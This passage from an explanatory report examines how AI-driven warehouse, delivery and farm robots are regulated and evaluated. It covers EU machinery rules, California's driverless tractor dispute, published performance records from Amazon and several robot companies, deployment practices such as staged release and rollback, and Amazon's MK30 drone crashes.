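Part 2 of R15.08 requires a risk assessment of each site before deployment. According to EHS Today, earlier robot standards applied mainly to manufacturers, while this one also applies to the warehouses that use the robots. The assessor looks for potholes, uneven floors, low obstructions and tight passages. A checklist for a new building is inadequate for a 40-year-old one with mixed flooring and irregularly placed columns.

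Safety also depends on the goods that robots handle. EHS Today describes a 2018 accident at a New Jersey fulfillment center in which a robot punctured a can of bear repellent and 24 workers went to hospital. The magazine argues that a site assessment would have caught the problem. It might have, but only if the assessor had checked what would happen if a robot crushed any of the stock. In a building with a million products, the assessor would need to group them by hazard and do so again when the range changes.

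### Guidance on AI in safety functions

None of these machine standards settles how to assess a learned component. The main international guidance is ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, published in January 2024. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. Digit 5's learned person detector is an example of the first, and a laser scanner that stops a VLA-controlled robot is an example of the second. The document therefore doesn't support a blanket ban on AI in safety functions, but it doesn't declare any particular use safe either.

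It sorts AI technologies by whether engineers can apply existing functional-safety standards to them fully, only with additional methods, or not at all. A small model might qualify for the first class if engineers can check its every output. A large neural network that processes camera images would need additional methods, such as testing across its operating conditions and monitoring for unfamiliar inputs.

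TR 5469 is a technical report, so it sets no requirements that a manufacturer could claim to meet. ISO and IEC are turning it into a series of technical specifications, TS 22440, which can set requirements. BSI says the series covers the same uses of AI and gives specific details on machine learning. Voting on a committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which will contain examples, closed on April 11, 2026. Until the whole series is available, assessors have to decide largely for themselves how much test evidence a learned detector needs, and two assessors could reach different answers about the same robot.

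### The European Union's machinery rules

Some of these checks will soon be compulsory in the European Union. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, sets the health and safety requirements that a machine must meet before anyone can sell it there. It replaces an older directive on January 20, 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026).

Manufacturers of six categories of product will need an outside body to assess conformity and won't be able to rely on their own declaration. One category, as listed in the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and another is machines with such systems built in. Both depend on whether the model has a safety function, so they may cover a learned detector that decides when a robot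 stops for people, but not a learned policy that only packs boxes.

Whether a model needs outside assessment depends on the meaning of "self-evolving". Most robots run a frozen model, whose weights stay the same until the manufacturer installs a new version. On a narrow reading, a frozen model doesn't evolve, so the manufacturer can assess it alone. Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues for a wide reading that covers most machine-learning components, even frozen ones, because they evolved during training and that evolution shows up in operation.

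The narrow reading is closer to the ordinary meaning of the words, and Intertek would profit from the wide one because it sells assessments. But the wide reading fits the rule's purpose better. An outside check is useful because nobody can work out a network's behavior by reading its code, whether the network is frozen or keeps learning. The European Commission's guide to the regulation should help, but IBF Solutions, a consultancy, describes the available chapters as drafts that may still change. A manufacturer that wrongly chose the narrow reading could be left with robots it can't legally sell, so the cautious choice is to pay for the assessment.

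The regulation also requires a self-evolving control system to keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and to allow the recording of data on safety-related decisions. These records would help an investigator find out why a robot failed to stop.

A second law, the AI Act, would have added its own requirements for high-risk AI in machinery. On July 27, 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) removed machinery from most of the AI Act. It also ordered the Commission to write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by August 2, 2028. Manufacturers should then need one assessment instead of two.

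The new requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, training data, human oversight and accuracy. They must also reflect its rules on monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents, which matter most for a detector whose accuracy falls as the lighting changes. The deadline for these additions is about 18 months after the Machinery Regulation starts to apply. In the meantime, the regulation's general safety requirements apply, and manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act to show that they conform. EUROGIP cautions that the effect of the change will depend on what the Commission writes.

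The amendment also narrows what counts as a safety component under the AI Act. AI whose only purpose is convenience, automation or better performance does not fulfill a safety function. But the definition still includes any component whose failure endangers people. A network that steers a tractor between trees is meant to automate driving, but its failure could send the tractor into a worker. Manufacturers and regulators are likely to disagree about cases like this.

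### California's rule on driverless tractors

California has a much older rule, and disputes over it since 2019 show how hard it is to approve a machine that has no safety record. Western Livestock Journal's *Farm groups seek new autonomous tractor regulation* dates the rule to 1977. It requires self-propelled farm equipment, when moving under its own power, to "have an operator stationed at the vehicular controls". It was meant to prevent rollovers and stop workers from jumping off moving machines. A narrow exception lets the operator of a machine that follows a furrow at up to 2 mph walk within 10 feet of the controls.

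In California, Cal/OSHA enforces workplace safety rules, and the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board writes them. In May 2019, the board refused a petition from the Association of Equipment Manufacturers (AEM) to allow driverless machines, after Cal/OSHA had found very little research on their safety.

In August 2021, after two years of planning and discussion, Cal/OSHA granted a temporary experimental variance that let two employers in Northern California use Monarch's tractors without a driver under strict conditions. Each tractor gave a warning when it detected a worker 16 to 33 feet away, slowed at 7 to 16 feet, and stopped if anyone came within 7 feet.

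Seven feet is about 2.1 m. With the brakes and 180 ms delay from the earlier stopping-distance example, a tractor moving at 1 m/s needs 1.5 m to stop before it reaches someone walking towards it, so the boundary is wide enough. At 2 m/s, it needs 3.2 m and would still be moving when it reached the person. The 7-foot boundary therefore protects people only if the tractor has already slowed enough in the zone outside it.

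Monarch petitioned the board in December 2021 to make similar terms available to everyone. A manufacturer would certify that its technology had completed up to 500 hours with an operator on board, then another 500 hours across all four seasons with a remote operator on site. Any accident or close call would block progress to the next stage. The proposal also required warning signs, emergency stop buttons and machines that stopped before anyone came within 7 feet. However, 1,000 hours without an accident can only show that accidents happen less than about once every 330 hours, and the manufacturer would have been certifying its own product.

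Cal/OSHA recommended refusal because it considered the rule clear and the data, including Monarch's accident-free hours, too limited. Kernazitskas, an engineer on the board's staff, thought the rule might be ambiguous, since a driverless tractor's normal controls may be on a laptop or phone. He recommended an advisory committee to discuss matters such as benchmarks for detecting people, restarting after a stop, and sensor testing.

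The board voted 4–3 against the petition in June 2022, Precision Farming Dealer reported. The board wanted to wait for the results of Monarch's variance. Several members also objected that the trial had left out farmworkers' unions. The chair, David Thomas, said in Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA board blocks driverless tractors in California*, "You have to have representative workers involved in this at some point."

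Cal/OSHA eased its position on driverless tractors in an August 2024 memo. The tractors may work where no employees are present, because an empty field isn't a workplace under the agency's jurisdiction. Growers can therefore spray or mow without exposing a driver to chemicals or rollovers, but Cal/OSHA doesn't check how the tractor would respond if somebody walked into the field.

### The four options

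In November 2024, the board ordered its staff to set up an advisory committee, whose goals included a plan for collecting data. Manufacturers, growers, unions, farmworker groups, regulators and engineers met three times in 2025, ending with a field demonstration in Salinas. Agri-Pulse describes the four options in the staff's report:

- Allow only light, low-powered and slow driverless machines in fields with people.
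- Require a safety driver or a nearby observer during testing, loosely following the state's staged approach to driverless cars.
- Require Cal/OSHA to approve driverless equipment before commercial use, with prompt reports of accidents and near misses.
- Make no new rule and keep using variances, which companies have to request case by case.

The first option had included proposed limits of 500 pounds, 20 horsepower and 2 mph. Cal-OSHA Reporter's *Flash Report* criticizes these as probably impossible to meet. The limits would exclude even the robots that treat vines with ultraviolet light at Bonterra's vineyards in Mendocino County, which weigh about 900 pounds each, roughly a tenth as much as a tractor with a spray rig, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Low weight and speed make a collision less harmful but don't protect anyone's eyes from ultraviolet light, which was the main danger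 in the strawberry robot's risk model.

Growers and manufacturers objected most strongly to prior approval. Michael Miiller of the California Association of Winegrape Growers said hundreds of applications would overwhelm Cal/OSHA. Connie Bowen, an investor, said young companies raise money to last 18 months and would fail if a permit took a year or more. Monarch's variance alone took two years to arrange, which supports their concerns. AEM's *California Advocacy* (2025) estimates that a staged process like the one for cars could take close to a decade, but AEM represents the companies that would have to go through it.

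Bryan Little of the California Farm Bureau wanted the board to allow machines that meet international standards. He called the current rule absurd because it applies only to agriculture, while similar machines already work without a rider in parks and along roadsides. His proposal would be quick, but the protection it offered would depend on the standard. The 2018 edition of ISO 18497 sets no minimum detection rate, so the board would need to add one.

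Supporters also argue that driverless tractors save lives. Tim Bucher, who runs the automation company Agtonomy, has rolled tractors himself and had friends who died in tractor accidents. Such accidents are a strong reason to take people out of the driver's seat, but since the 2024 memo, growers can already do that in empty fields. Where other people are working, the benefit to the driver has to be weighed against a new risk to those workers, who may have had no say in the decision.

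Labor representatives wanted better evidence first. Rob Carrion of Operating Engineers Local 3 asked for more information on accidents and near misses. Injury records can't provide this information because they don't separate driverless tractors from ordinary ones. Labor advocates also fear job losses, but that issue is outside Cal/OSHA's authority.

Shutske and other safety experts proposed that manufacturers follow design standards and install recorders that capture near misses, and that growers mark off the machine's area and notify workers. Each model meant to operate near people would then need a final review of its performance. This would focus the review on the machines most likely to hurt someone, and the recorders would supply the data that both sides say they lack.

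### Where the dispute stands

The board took no vote in November 2025. AEM says the board told the committee to find a faster solution, but Agri-Pulse reported that the chair, Joe Alioto, called the staff's report purely informational and said no decision would come soon. Later events fit Agri-Pulse's account better. The 1970s rule still applied on August 31, 2026, and The Mendocino Voice found that by then the board had not begun formal rulemaking or put the subject on any agenda that year.

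The board had also lost its main source of evidence. In November 2025, Monarch filed notices that it was laying off 97 workers. Monarch's variance was valid for up to five years, so it would have expired in August 2026 unless Cal/OSHA extended it. Miiller told The Mendocino Voice that the unions want data from California farms but that existing law makes this data impossible to collect.

That is a little too strong, since a company can still apply for a variance, as Agtonomy did in January 2025. A company could also get part of the data faster. The 2024 memo appears to let it test a driverless tractor against dummies in an empty field if its staff stay outside and move the dummies by remote control. Those conditions would allow the 500 hours of dummy trials described earlier. The trials wouldn't show how real workers behave around the tractor, but they would let the board set a detection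 benchmark before anyone had to share a field with it.

The memo needs to clarify whether an attendant counts as an employee in the work area. At Bonterra, a person in the field controls the ultraviolet robots. Angela Godwin, the county's agricultural commissioner, considers such night work consistent with the empty-field exemption, but Cal/OSHA hasn't confirmed this. If the attendant did count, growers would have to remove the person best placed to stop the machine in order to keep the exemption.

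### Changes after approval

Approval applies to the conditions that the manufacturer or site declared, and those can change within weeks. A site assessment for 20 robots is weak evidence about the same floor with 50, as Negri's delay scenario showed. A warehouse can list in advance the changes that require a new assessment, such as more robots, different lighting, a new floor coating or a new class of goods. Gradual changes are harder to catch because no single day's change is large enough to prompt a new assessment.

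Software changes raise a similar problem. Under the EU's new rules, anyone who modifies machinery will have to assess the risk (Baker McKenzie, 2025), and anyone who makes a "substantial modification" will take on the manufacturer's duties. But that term covers only changes that the original manufacturer did not foresee or plan. A manufacturer that planned from the start to retrain its detector every month could argue that none of these updates is a substantial modification. If an outside body certified the detector, the manufacturer must still report changes that could affect its conformity, and almost any retraining could affect it.

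Official approval may be out of date when it arrives. If California took a year to review a tractor and the company retrained its detector every three months, the state would be approving a version the company had already replaced several times. Keeping the safety function separate from the robot's control policy avoids most of this problem. Where the safety function is itself a learned model, the approval could include a fixed set of tests that every new version has to pass, with the same dummies, lighting and weather that the first version faced.

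## Performance records from warehouses, delivery operations and farms

Once a robot is at work, its operator can count what it does instead of relying on an assessor's predictions. Many companies publish only a total or a single percentage. Amazon published much more about its stowing arm, including the failures, their causes and how the company counted them.

### Amazon's 100,000 stow attempts

Hudson and colleagues deployed the arm in a large warehouse, where it made more than 500,000 stows. They analyzed the most recent 100,000 attempts. People labeled the outcome of every attempt. The table separates attempts in which the arm put an item into free space from those in which it first swept other items aside.

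| | All attempts | Into free space | After a sweep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts | 100,000 | 79,795 | 20,204 |
| Successful | 85.86% | 90.72% | 66.67% |
| Unproductive (item kept in the gripper) | 9.31% | 5.68% | 23.66% |
| Defective | 4.83% | 3.60% | 9.68% |

Sweeps made up a fifth of the attempts but caused two fifths of the defects. Most defects were drops (3,767). The arm damaged goods in 244 attempts and left some other problem, such as an item sticking out of its bin, in another 819.

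In March 2025, the robots stored an average of 224 items an hour. That figure counts only items that went in, so the arm must have made more attempts:

$$\frac{224}{0.8586} \approx 261 \text{ attempts an hour}, \qquad 261 \times 0.0483 \approx 12.6 \text{ defects an hour}$$

If the defect rate that month matched the rate in the 100,000 attempts, each arm caused a defect about every five minutes, or about 250 in a 20-hour day, including 13 damaged items. Each arm also had about 24 unproductive cycles an hour. Hudson and colleagues want to cut unproductive cycles from 9% to 3%, but they expect reducing defects to take most of the effort as Amazon installs more arms.

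### Why stows fail

In 4.8% of attempts, the tool that opens the elastic bands failed to clear them completely. The arm still tried to insert the item, because this took only one to four more seconds and 60% of these attempts succeeded. Bands sometimes flung the item back out of the bin, and they caused 19% of all drops.

If the arm aborted whenever a band was in the way, it would lose about 2,900 successful stows per 100,000 attempts and avoid about 700 drops, or about four stows lost for each drop avoided. Four repeat attempts take about a minute, so aborting is worthwhile if a drop takes longer than that to clear. The engineers are developing software to decide when the arm should abort.

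Misjudged space is another common cause of failure. Before a sweep, the software estimated the available width from camera images. These estimates averaged 36 mm too low, with a standard deviation of 40 mm. After the arm had measured by touch how far the contents would move, the average error almost disappeared, but the standard deviation was still 34 mm. In one failed sweep, a clear plastic package sat partly hidden behind the lip of the bin, and its ridges jammed the other items as the arm pushed them together.

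Soft items are difficult for the arm to handle because they don't transmit force reliably. A stuffed toy in a plastic bag caught on the edge of a bin, bent downwards and slid to the floor, and the force sensors didn't clearly register the problem. The arm also has difficulty detecting whether it has released an item less than about 2 mm thick. Hudson and colleagues think the arm needs to monitor the item with a camera during insertion, which it doesn't yet do.

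Falls caused more than a quarter of the damage. Another 14% was to books, whose pages folded back when they hit a neighboring item, and 10% was to light boxes that the gripper crushed. The gripper squeezed every item with the same force, 80 newtons, which is roughly the weight of an 8 kg object.

### The arm's speed compared with people

The arm was about 8% slower than people working on the same floor, who stowed 243 items an hour. Comparing the same floor matters because the incoming goods and the fullness of the pods both affect speed. People were faster with small items but slowed down when they had to crouch or climb a stepladder. Hudson and colleagues estimate that if the arms stowed only in the top rows, the human workers would be 4.5% faster and would not need ladders.

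At Amazon, one worker inspects and loads the goods for three robotic arms, so the labor saved depends on their combined output rather than the speed of each arm. Together the arms stow 672 items an hour, nearly three times as many as a person stows by hand. They also cause about 38 defects an hour. If each defect took a minute to fix, the repairs would use up much of the labor saved, reducing output to about 410 items per hour of human work, before counting maintenance.

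In these comparisons, fixed rules determined the arm's movements. Hudson and colleagues also tested the learned risk model, which estimates each attempt's chance of success. They randomly assigned each pod arriving at one workcell to the rules or the model. The arm averaged 307.6 items an hour with the rules, over 695 pods, and 326 with the model, over 227 pods. They report an improvement of about 7%, though the averages give 6%.

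Random assignment makes it unlikely that the model received emptier pods. But both averages are far above the 224 items an hour that the rules achieved over the whole month, so 326 items an hour isn't a realistic forecast for a normal month. The published comparison also covers only speed, and a model that accepts riskier attempts could stow faster but drop more items.

### Models that choose which package to pick

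The published success rates for Amazon's Robin arms, which lift packages out of piles, vary by sample. *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* reports a 98% success rate over more than 200 million picks. In a smaller validation sample, the learned ranking model succeeded in 96.20% of picks, compared with 95.02% for the older rules. In a later fleet test, a very similar version of the model succeeded in 92.78%.

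In the validation sample, the robots could choose off-center picks, which are harder and may explain part of the gap. That can't explain the lower rate in the fleet test, where the arms picked near the center. The comparisons within each test are more useful than the rates, because both methods were tested on the same packages and equipment. In the validation sample, the model cut failures by 24%.

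### Nomagic, Ultra and Digit

Nomagic, a Polish company, makes robot arms that pick and pack online orders. It installed its first vision-language-action (VLA) model at Brack.Alltron, a Swiss online retailer, to handle the situations where the robots most often got stuck. The company says this roughly halved the rate of calls for help with its robots (Kahn, 2026, *Nomagic’s new AI lab headed by former Google DeepMind researcher claims success*).

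The article doesn't give the starting rate, so it's unclear how much that improvement matters. Nomagic's chief scientist, Markus Wulfmeier, says one call an hour can be enough to make a robot uneconomical, so a drop from two calls an hour to one would still leave it too dependent on people. If the rate fell from two calls a night to one, a warehouse could perhaps run without night staff. Brack.Alltron's founder says the robots now work through nights and Sundays, which suggests that calls are fairly rare.

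Nomagic also says that its VLA doesn't reach 99.9% success by itself. The company's older, conventional software catches the model's errors and enforces safety, so the halved rate is for the two systems combined.

Ultra, an American company, uses Physical Intelligence's models in robots that pack orders in customers' warehouses. Physical Intelligence (2026) published an account that Ultra wrote for it, including a continuous video of a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. If that figure is a share of working time, people controlled or corrected the robot for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. Packing real orders at a customer's site is good evidence that the robot can do useful work. But one shift can't show how much autonomy varies, and the company chose which shift to publish.

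Agility Robotics announced in November 2025 that its Digit humanoids had moved more than 100,000 totes at GXO's warehouse in Georgia. That is an average of about 200 totes a day since the companies signed their contract in June 2024, which a person moving one tote a minute could do in less than three and a half hours. The total is evidence that a customer kept using the robots for well over a year, but judging their speed and reliability would also require knowing how many robots there were, how many hours they worked and how often they dropped totes.

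### Figure's 200-hour run

Figure's humanoids sorted packages on a livestream for 200 hours. The run took place at the company's San Jose headquarters, according to Humanoid.guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream*. One robot at a time picked up small packages and placed them on a belt with the barcode facing down, while two others charged. An investor said the conveyor was a large loop and the same packages kept returning. If so, the three robots practiced on a limited set of objects, just as Monarch's tractors worked among the same vines.

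Figure AI says its F.03 humanoid robots sorted about 250,000 packages in 200 hours, or one every 2.9 seconds, according to Particle.news' *Figure AI Says F.03 Humanoids Completed 200‑Hour Sorting Run*. In a separate ten-hour contest, a robot sorted 12,732 packages and a human intern sorted 12,924 (heise online, *Figure AI demonstrates robot in 200-hour work deployment*). Rivière and Denain had judged Figure's robot to be about four times slower than an average worker in an earlier one-hour demonstration, so the contest result is a large improvement.

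Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, claimed "zero failures" after the first 30,000 packages. Viewers saw robots drop packages, and Ayanna Howard, a roboticist at Ohio State University, noticed barcodes facing the wrong way. Adcock was presumably counting only breakdowns that stopped the work. In a warehouse, a person may need to turn over a package with a hidden barcode, so it should count as a failure. If the robots got 99% of packages right, they would still make 2,500 mistakes in 250,000 packages.

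Millions of people could spot visible errors on the livestream, but they couldn't inspect the software or confirm Adcock's statement that nobody was helping remotely. TechRepublic's *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo* points out that the results came from the company's own broadcast, without an independent audit. Figure had planned to run the robots for only eight hours, and extended the test because it was going well. If the robots had broken down after nine hours, the company could have announced a successful eight-hour test.

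### Delivery robots and farm machines

The available records on delivery robots mostly show how widely companies use them. Rivière and Denain describe wheeled robots that have delivered for Uber Eats in Japan for nearly two years, four-legged robots for Just Eat in Britain, and drones for DoorDash in Charlotte, all operating in small zones. Operators told the researchers that they considered the drones highly reliable, but operators have an interest in saying so.

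Starship, which makes wheeled delivery robots, had reported more than nine million deliveries by October 2025. Like the tote count for Digit, this figure is a count of completed jobs. If a robot got stuck in a road once in every 10,000 deliveries, the company would have had about 900 such incidents while still completing almost every order. A city deciding whether to allow the robots would need to know how often they block a road or wheelchair ramp, and for how long.

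Harvesting robots have lower success rates than warehouse arms. In *Development of a sweet pepper harvesting robot* (2020), Arad and colleagues tested a robot in a commercial greenhouse for four weeks. It harvested 61% of the peppers in the crop conditions that suited it best, but 18% in the crop as normally grown. Harvesting a pepper took 24 seconds on average.

Williams and colleagues tested a four-armed kiwifruit robot in a commercial orchard (*Robotic kiwifruit harvesting using machine vision, convolutional neural networks, and robotic arms*, 2019). It picked 51% of all the fruit, at 5.5 seconds each. The percentage would have been higher if it had included only fruit the arms could reach, but a grower has to pay someone to pick the rest. The trial is several years old, and newer perception models would probably find more of the fruit, but they wouldn't help the arms reach fruit blocked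 by branches.

A useful measure for a driverless tractor would be how often it stops per hour, with stops for real obstacles counted separately from false alarms. Monarch's figure of 1,300 accident-free hours doesn't include this. A tractor could have the same accident record but stop so often for birds that it fails to finish a field.

### Why the percentages can't be ranked

| Record | Published figure | Basis | What the figure leaves out |
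|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's stowing arm | 85.86% successful | 100,000 attempts | Goods that a worker removed beforehand |
| Amazon's Robin | 98% successful | Over 200 million picks | Packages that the arm never tried to pick |
| Nomagic | Interventions roughly halved | The company's earlier rate | Stoppages that the robot didn't cause |
| Ultra | 96.4% autonomous | One shift | All other shifts |
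| Digit | Over 100,000 totes | Total moved | Attempts, working hours and drops |
| Figure | About 250,000 packages | 200 hours | Packages with the barcode facing the wrong way |

This table can't show whether Ultra's packing robot is better than Amazon's stowing arm, because the two do different tasks. The stowing arm pushes items into crowded fabric bins, while Ultra's robot packs orders at a workstation. Ultra's percentage also measures how much the robot did by itself, not whether each attempt succeeded.

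Several different percentages can accurately describe the same robot's performance. In the same 100,000 attempts, Amazon's arm succeeded 85.9% of the time, avoided a defect 95.2% of the time and avoided damaging anything 99.8% of the time. A company could truthfully publish only the last figure, but a warehouse manager who mistook it for the success rate would hire far too few people to deal with drops.

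Excluding items has a similar effect. Amazon's arm receives only goods that suit it, which is sensible because people can stow the rest. But a competitor's robot that had to accept every product could have a lower success rate even if it were the better machine.

Remote help can also make a robot look more reliable than it is. Ultra's staff step in when the model has trouble, so the customer receives correctly packed orders either way. A success rate based on finished orders would measure the robot and its helpers together. To make records comparable, companies would need to report all attempts, all human help and the time per item, as Arkhangelskiy did for the bin-picking robots in PhAIL.

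Published records also probably show better than average performance, because companies can keep quiet about failed pilots. Independent reporting sometimes corrects this bias. In February 2025, Figure's CEO, Brett Adcock, said a "fleet" of its robots was performing "end-to-end operations" for BMW. A BMW spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that until some time in March, a robot had only practiced picking up and placing parts outside production hours, and that a single robot then began doing this during production.

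### Silent trials and small pilots

BMW's approach was more cautious than Adcock described, and it is a reasonable way to introduce a robot. A company can limit the harm from mistakes by gradually giving a new system more responsibility, and the same approach is useful when updating a robot that already works.

The safest step is a silent trial, in which a new model receives data from a working robot while the old software keeps control. Engineers record what the new model would have done and compare it with what happened. In a version of this at Amazon that used stored data, Hudson and colleagues had a new model predict the free space in each bin from old images and product descriptions. The model didn't control the arm, so a bad prediction couldn't cause it to drop anything. The model's typical error was about 2.5 cm, compared with 4.0 cm for the software in use.

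In a silent trial, the robot tries only the actions that the old software chose. If the new model would have picked a different item, nobody knows whether that pick would have worked. Wang, van Baar and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success*. They had records of ordinary picks, which succeeded about 11 times for every failure, and a smaller set of random picks, often of partly covered items, which succeeded only 4.4 times for every failure.

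The model, trained on ordinary picks, scored the successful pick above the failed one in 90.6% of pairs of ordinary picks but only 85.9% of pairs of random picks. Testing it on ordinary picks alone would therefore have overstated how well it judges unusual ones. Training on about 8,500 random picks raised the figure for random pairs to 88.1%. None of these figures is a success rate for the robot, because the new model hadn't chosen any of the picks.

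A pilot fills this gap by letting the new system control a few robots under close supervision. BMW began with one robot outside production hours, when a dropped part couldn't hold up the line. Nomagic started its VLA with one customer and kept the older software around it. A pilot is also the best time for people to label every attempt, as Amazon did, because the robot's own records can miss failures. Amazon's arm detected drops and unproductive cycles automatically, but people had to find the damage.

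### Staged release

If the pilot goes well, the company can use the new version for more of the work. Amazon used to compare Robin's performance before and after each change. Li, Keipour and colleagues (2023) explain in *Pick Planning Strategies for Large-Scale Package Manipulation* that such comparisons can be biased and are unreliable when the differences are small. For example, if a change goes live just as the holiday rush begins, a different mix of packages could hide an improvement or create the appearance of one.

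Amazon ran six methods at the same time across the fleet, each on a small share of the picks, about 1.16 million. The older rules succeeded in 92.28% of their picks. The success rate rose to 92.78% when the learned model was used only to break ties between packages, and to 93.73% when it ranked all the packages.

These differences are far too large to be due to chance, because with this many picks the margin of error for each rate is only about 0.05 points. The best method would prevent about 72,000 failed picks a day in a fleet that makes 5 million. The cautious version of the model, which kept more of the old rules, would have achieved only a third of the improvement. But if the bolder version had performed worse, most of the fleet would have been unaffected.

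Assigning individual picks to different methods works well for arms that operate separately, but less well for mobile robots, which get in each other's way. A new route planner might perform perfectly on 5% of the robots and cause a traffic jam when all of them follow it. In Negri's hazard analysis for Amazon, the dangerous delay likewise appeared only after the fleet had grown. Mobile robots therefore need staged releases, with a pause at each stage to measure delays and near misses.

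### Remote assistance

With remote staff, a company can deploy a robot that cannot yet handle every situation. The staff look through the robot's cameras, correct any problem and let it continue. At Ultra, these corrections also become training data, so the model gains new examples of the situations it handles worst.

The number of robots that one person can look after depends on how often they need help at the same time. At 96.4% autonomy, a robot needs help 3.6% of the time, so one person could serve 27 robots if their calls never overlapped. If 20 robots need help independently of each other, two or more will need it at once about 16% of the time, and some will have to wait. Waiting is safe for a packing robot but not for a delivery robot in the middle of a road.

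Robots' calls for help aren't independent when one problem can affect many robots at once. A new type of packaging could confuse every packing robot on the same morning, and a network failure could cut off the whole fleet from its helpers. The company should therefore plan for its worst hour, and each robot needs a safe way to wait without a connection.

### Drift checks

Performance can decline even if nobody changes the software. Li and colleagues found that many of the failures Robin's model hadn't predicted came from worn or faulty suction cups. The model had no information about the cups' condition. They plan to use the model to monitor the robots' health, since a station that fails much more often than predicted probably has a mechanical problem.

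For example, suppose the model predicts a 2% failure rate for the next 1,000 picks at one station. Chance alone would usually produce between 11 and 29 failures, so if there were 40, a technician should look at the cups. This check is better than a fixed limit on failures because it allows for more failures at stations that receive many difficult packages, such as crumpled bags.

Engineers could check the stowing arm's cameras in a similar way. The arm measures the actual width of the gap after each sweep, so engineers can compare that measurement with the estimate from the images. In a 20-hour day, an arm makes roughly 700 sweeps based on camera estimates alone, enough to measure the average error to within about 3 mm. If a camera slipped and the average error grew by 5 mm, engineers could detect the change within a day or so.

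These checks work because the robot gets feedback on whether its prediction was right. It gets none when it fails to detect a person, so person detection needs separate checks, such as the dummy tests described earlier.

### Retraining and regression tests

When a model's performance drifts, engineers can retrain it on newer data. The Robin team reports that newer data improved its model, but the evidence is mixed. For picks near the center of a package, the share of pairs that the model ranked correctly rose from 72.5% to 75.5%. For picks anywhere on the package, it barely changed, from 80.7% to 80.2%. The newer training set was also much larger, so its size could explain the improvement.

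Varying the training data helped more. When the team replaced about a tenth of the newer data with picks from random positions, the score for picks anywhere on the package rose from 80.2% to 84.8%, and the score for central picks didn't fall. Data from customers' sites can also add variety. When Physical Intelligence added data from Weave, a company whose robots fold laundry, interventions per load fell by half.

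Before a retrained model goes back on the robot, it should pass regression tests, which check that it can still do what the old version did. These tests have to cover more than the fault that engineers set out to fix. For example, Hudson and colleagues suggest that Amazon's robotic arm grip light boxes less firmly, because it crushed about 24 of them in 100,000 attempts. But the arm also dropped 3,767 items. If the weaker grip increased drops by 1%, it would cause more defects than it prevented. A test that used only light boxes would miss this, so the engineers would also need to test heavy, slippery and wrongly labeled items.

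An update such as the learned risk model can make earlier results obsolete. The 4.83% defect rate comes from attempts that the old rules selected. The new model selects different attempts, so Amazon would need to count defects again before using a defect rate to plan staffing, even if the camera, gripper and motors stay the same. A safety case that relied on the old rate would also need the new count.

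### Rollback

Rollback means returning to an earlier version when an update performs badly. It works best if the company decides beforehand what would trigger it, because engineers who have spent months on an update may be tempted to wait for more data.

When a failure is common, an operator can quickly tell whether an update has made it more frequent. One Amazon stowing arm makes about 5,200 attempts a day and damages about 13 items. If an update doubled the damage rate, the count would rise to about 26, which would rarely happen by chance at the old rate, so Amazon could reverse the update after one day's data from a single arm. Serious accidents are far too rare to detect a change this way, so the decision to reverse an update has to rely on earlier warning signs, such as a robot failing to detect a test dummy or stopping late.

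The old version also has to remain usable. In the Robin test, the older rules and the new model ran side by side, so Amazon had a working alternative to each new method. Nomagic's conventional software gives it a similar fallback for now, but the company expects better models to replace parts of that software, and each replacement will make it harder to return to the old system.

An old model may not work as it did before if engineers have since replaced the gripper or moved a camera, because it has never controlled the new hardware setup. The company should therefore save the model together with its calibration, alarm thresholds and control software, and rerun the regression tests on the old version whenever the hardware changes.

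## Accident investigations and injury statistics

Some weaknesses are discovered only after a robot has crashed or hurt someone. An accident investigation can show in detail how one event led to the next, but not how often such accidents happen. Injury statistics can show their frequency if someone records both injuries and hours worked.

### Drones that cut their own power

On December 16, 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones crashed at the company's test range in Pendleton, Oregon. According to SupplyChainBrain's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes*, a reprint of a Bloomberg report, the first had dropped its package at a dummy house and flown back to its landing pad when it cut power to its six propellers at 217 feet (66 m) and fell. Four minutes later, the second did the same at 183 feet.

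The MK30 used lidar to measure its height, by timing a laser pulse's trip to the ground and back. If the trip takes a time $t$ and light travels at speed $c$, the height is

$$h = \frac{ct}{2}$$

At a height of 66 m, a lidar echo from the ground takes about 0.44 microseconds to return. An echo from a raindrop half a meter below the sensor would take about 0.003 microseconds, and if the software mistook that echo for the ground, the drone would appear to have almost landed. DroneDJ (2025) reports that Amazon had recently made a software change that increased the lidar's sensitivity. After the false readings, the software shut down the propellers, as it would after a real landing.

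The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates aviation accidents in the United States, blamed a wrong altitude indication from a recent software update. Its finding, reproduced in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, doesn't mention rain. Bloomberg reported that the drones were flying through light rain and that the update had made their lidar more prone to errors in rain. However, according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*, the NTSB's final report records no rain in the area that day. A weather station can miss a light shower nearby, which may explain the conflict, but the evidence that the software update was at fault is strong whether or not it rained.

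The previous model, the MK27, had two metal prongs underneath that pushed in when it touched the ground. One of Bloomberg's sources said the MK27's software confirmed a landing only if at least two of three sensors (the lidar and the two prongs) agreed, so a false lidar reading alone could not have confirmed a landing in mid-air. Amazon left the prongs off the MK30, perhaps because the new drone drops packages from about 13 feet and doesn't need to land in customers' yards. But the MK30 still lands at its base, where the prongs would have kept a wrong altitude reading from stopping the motors too early.

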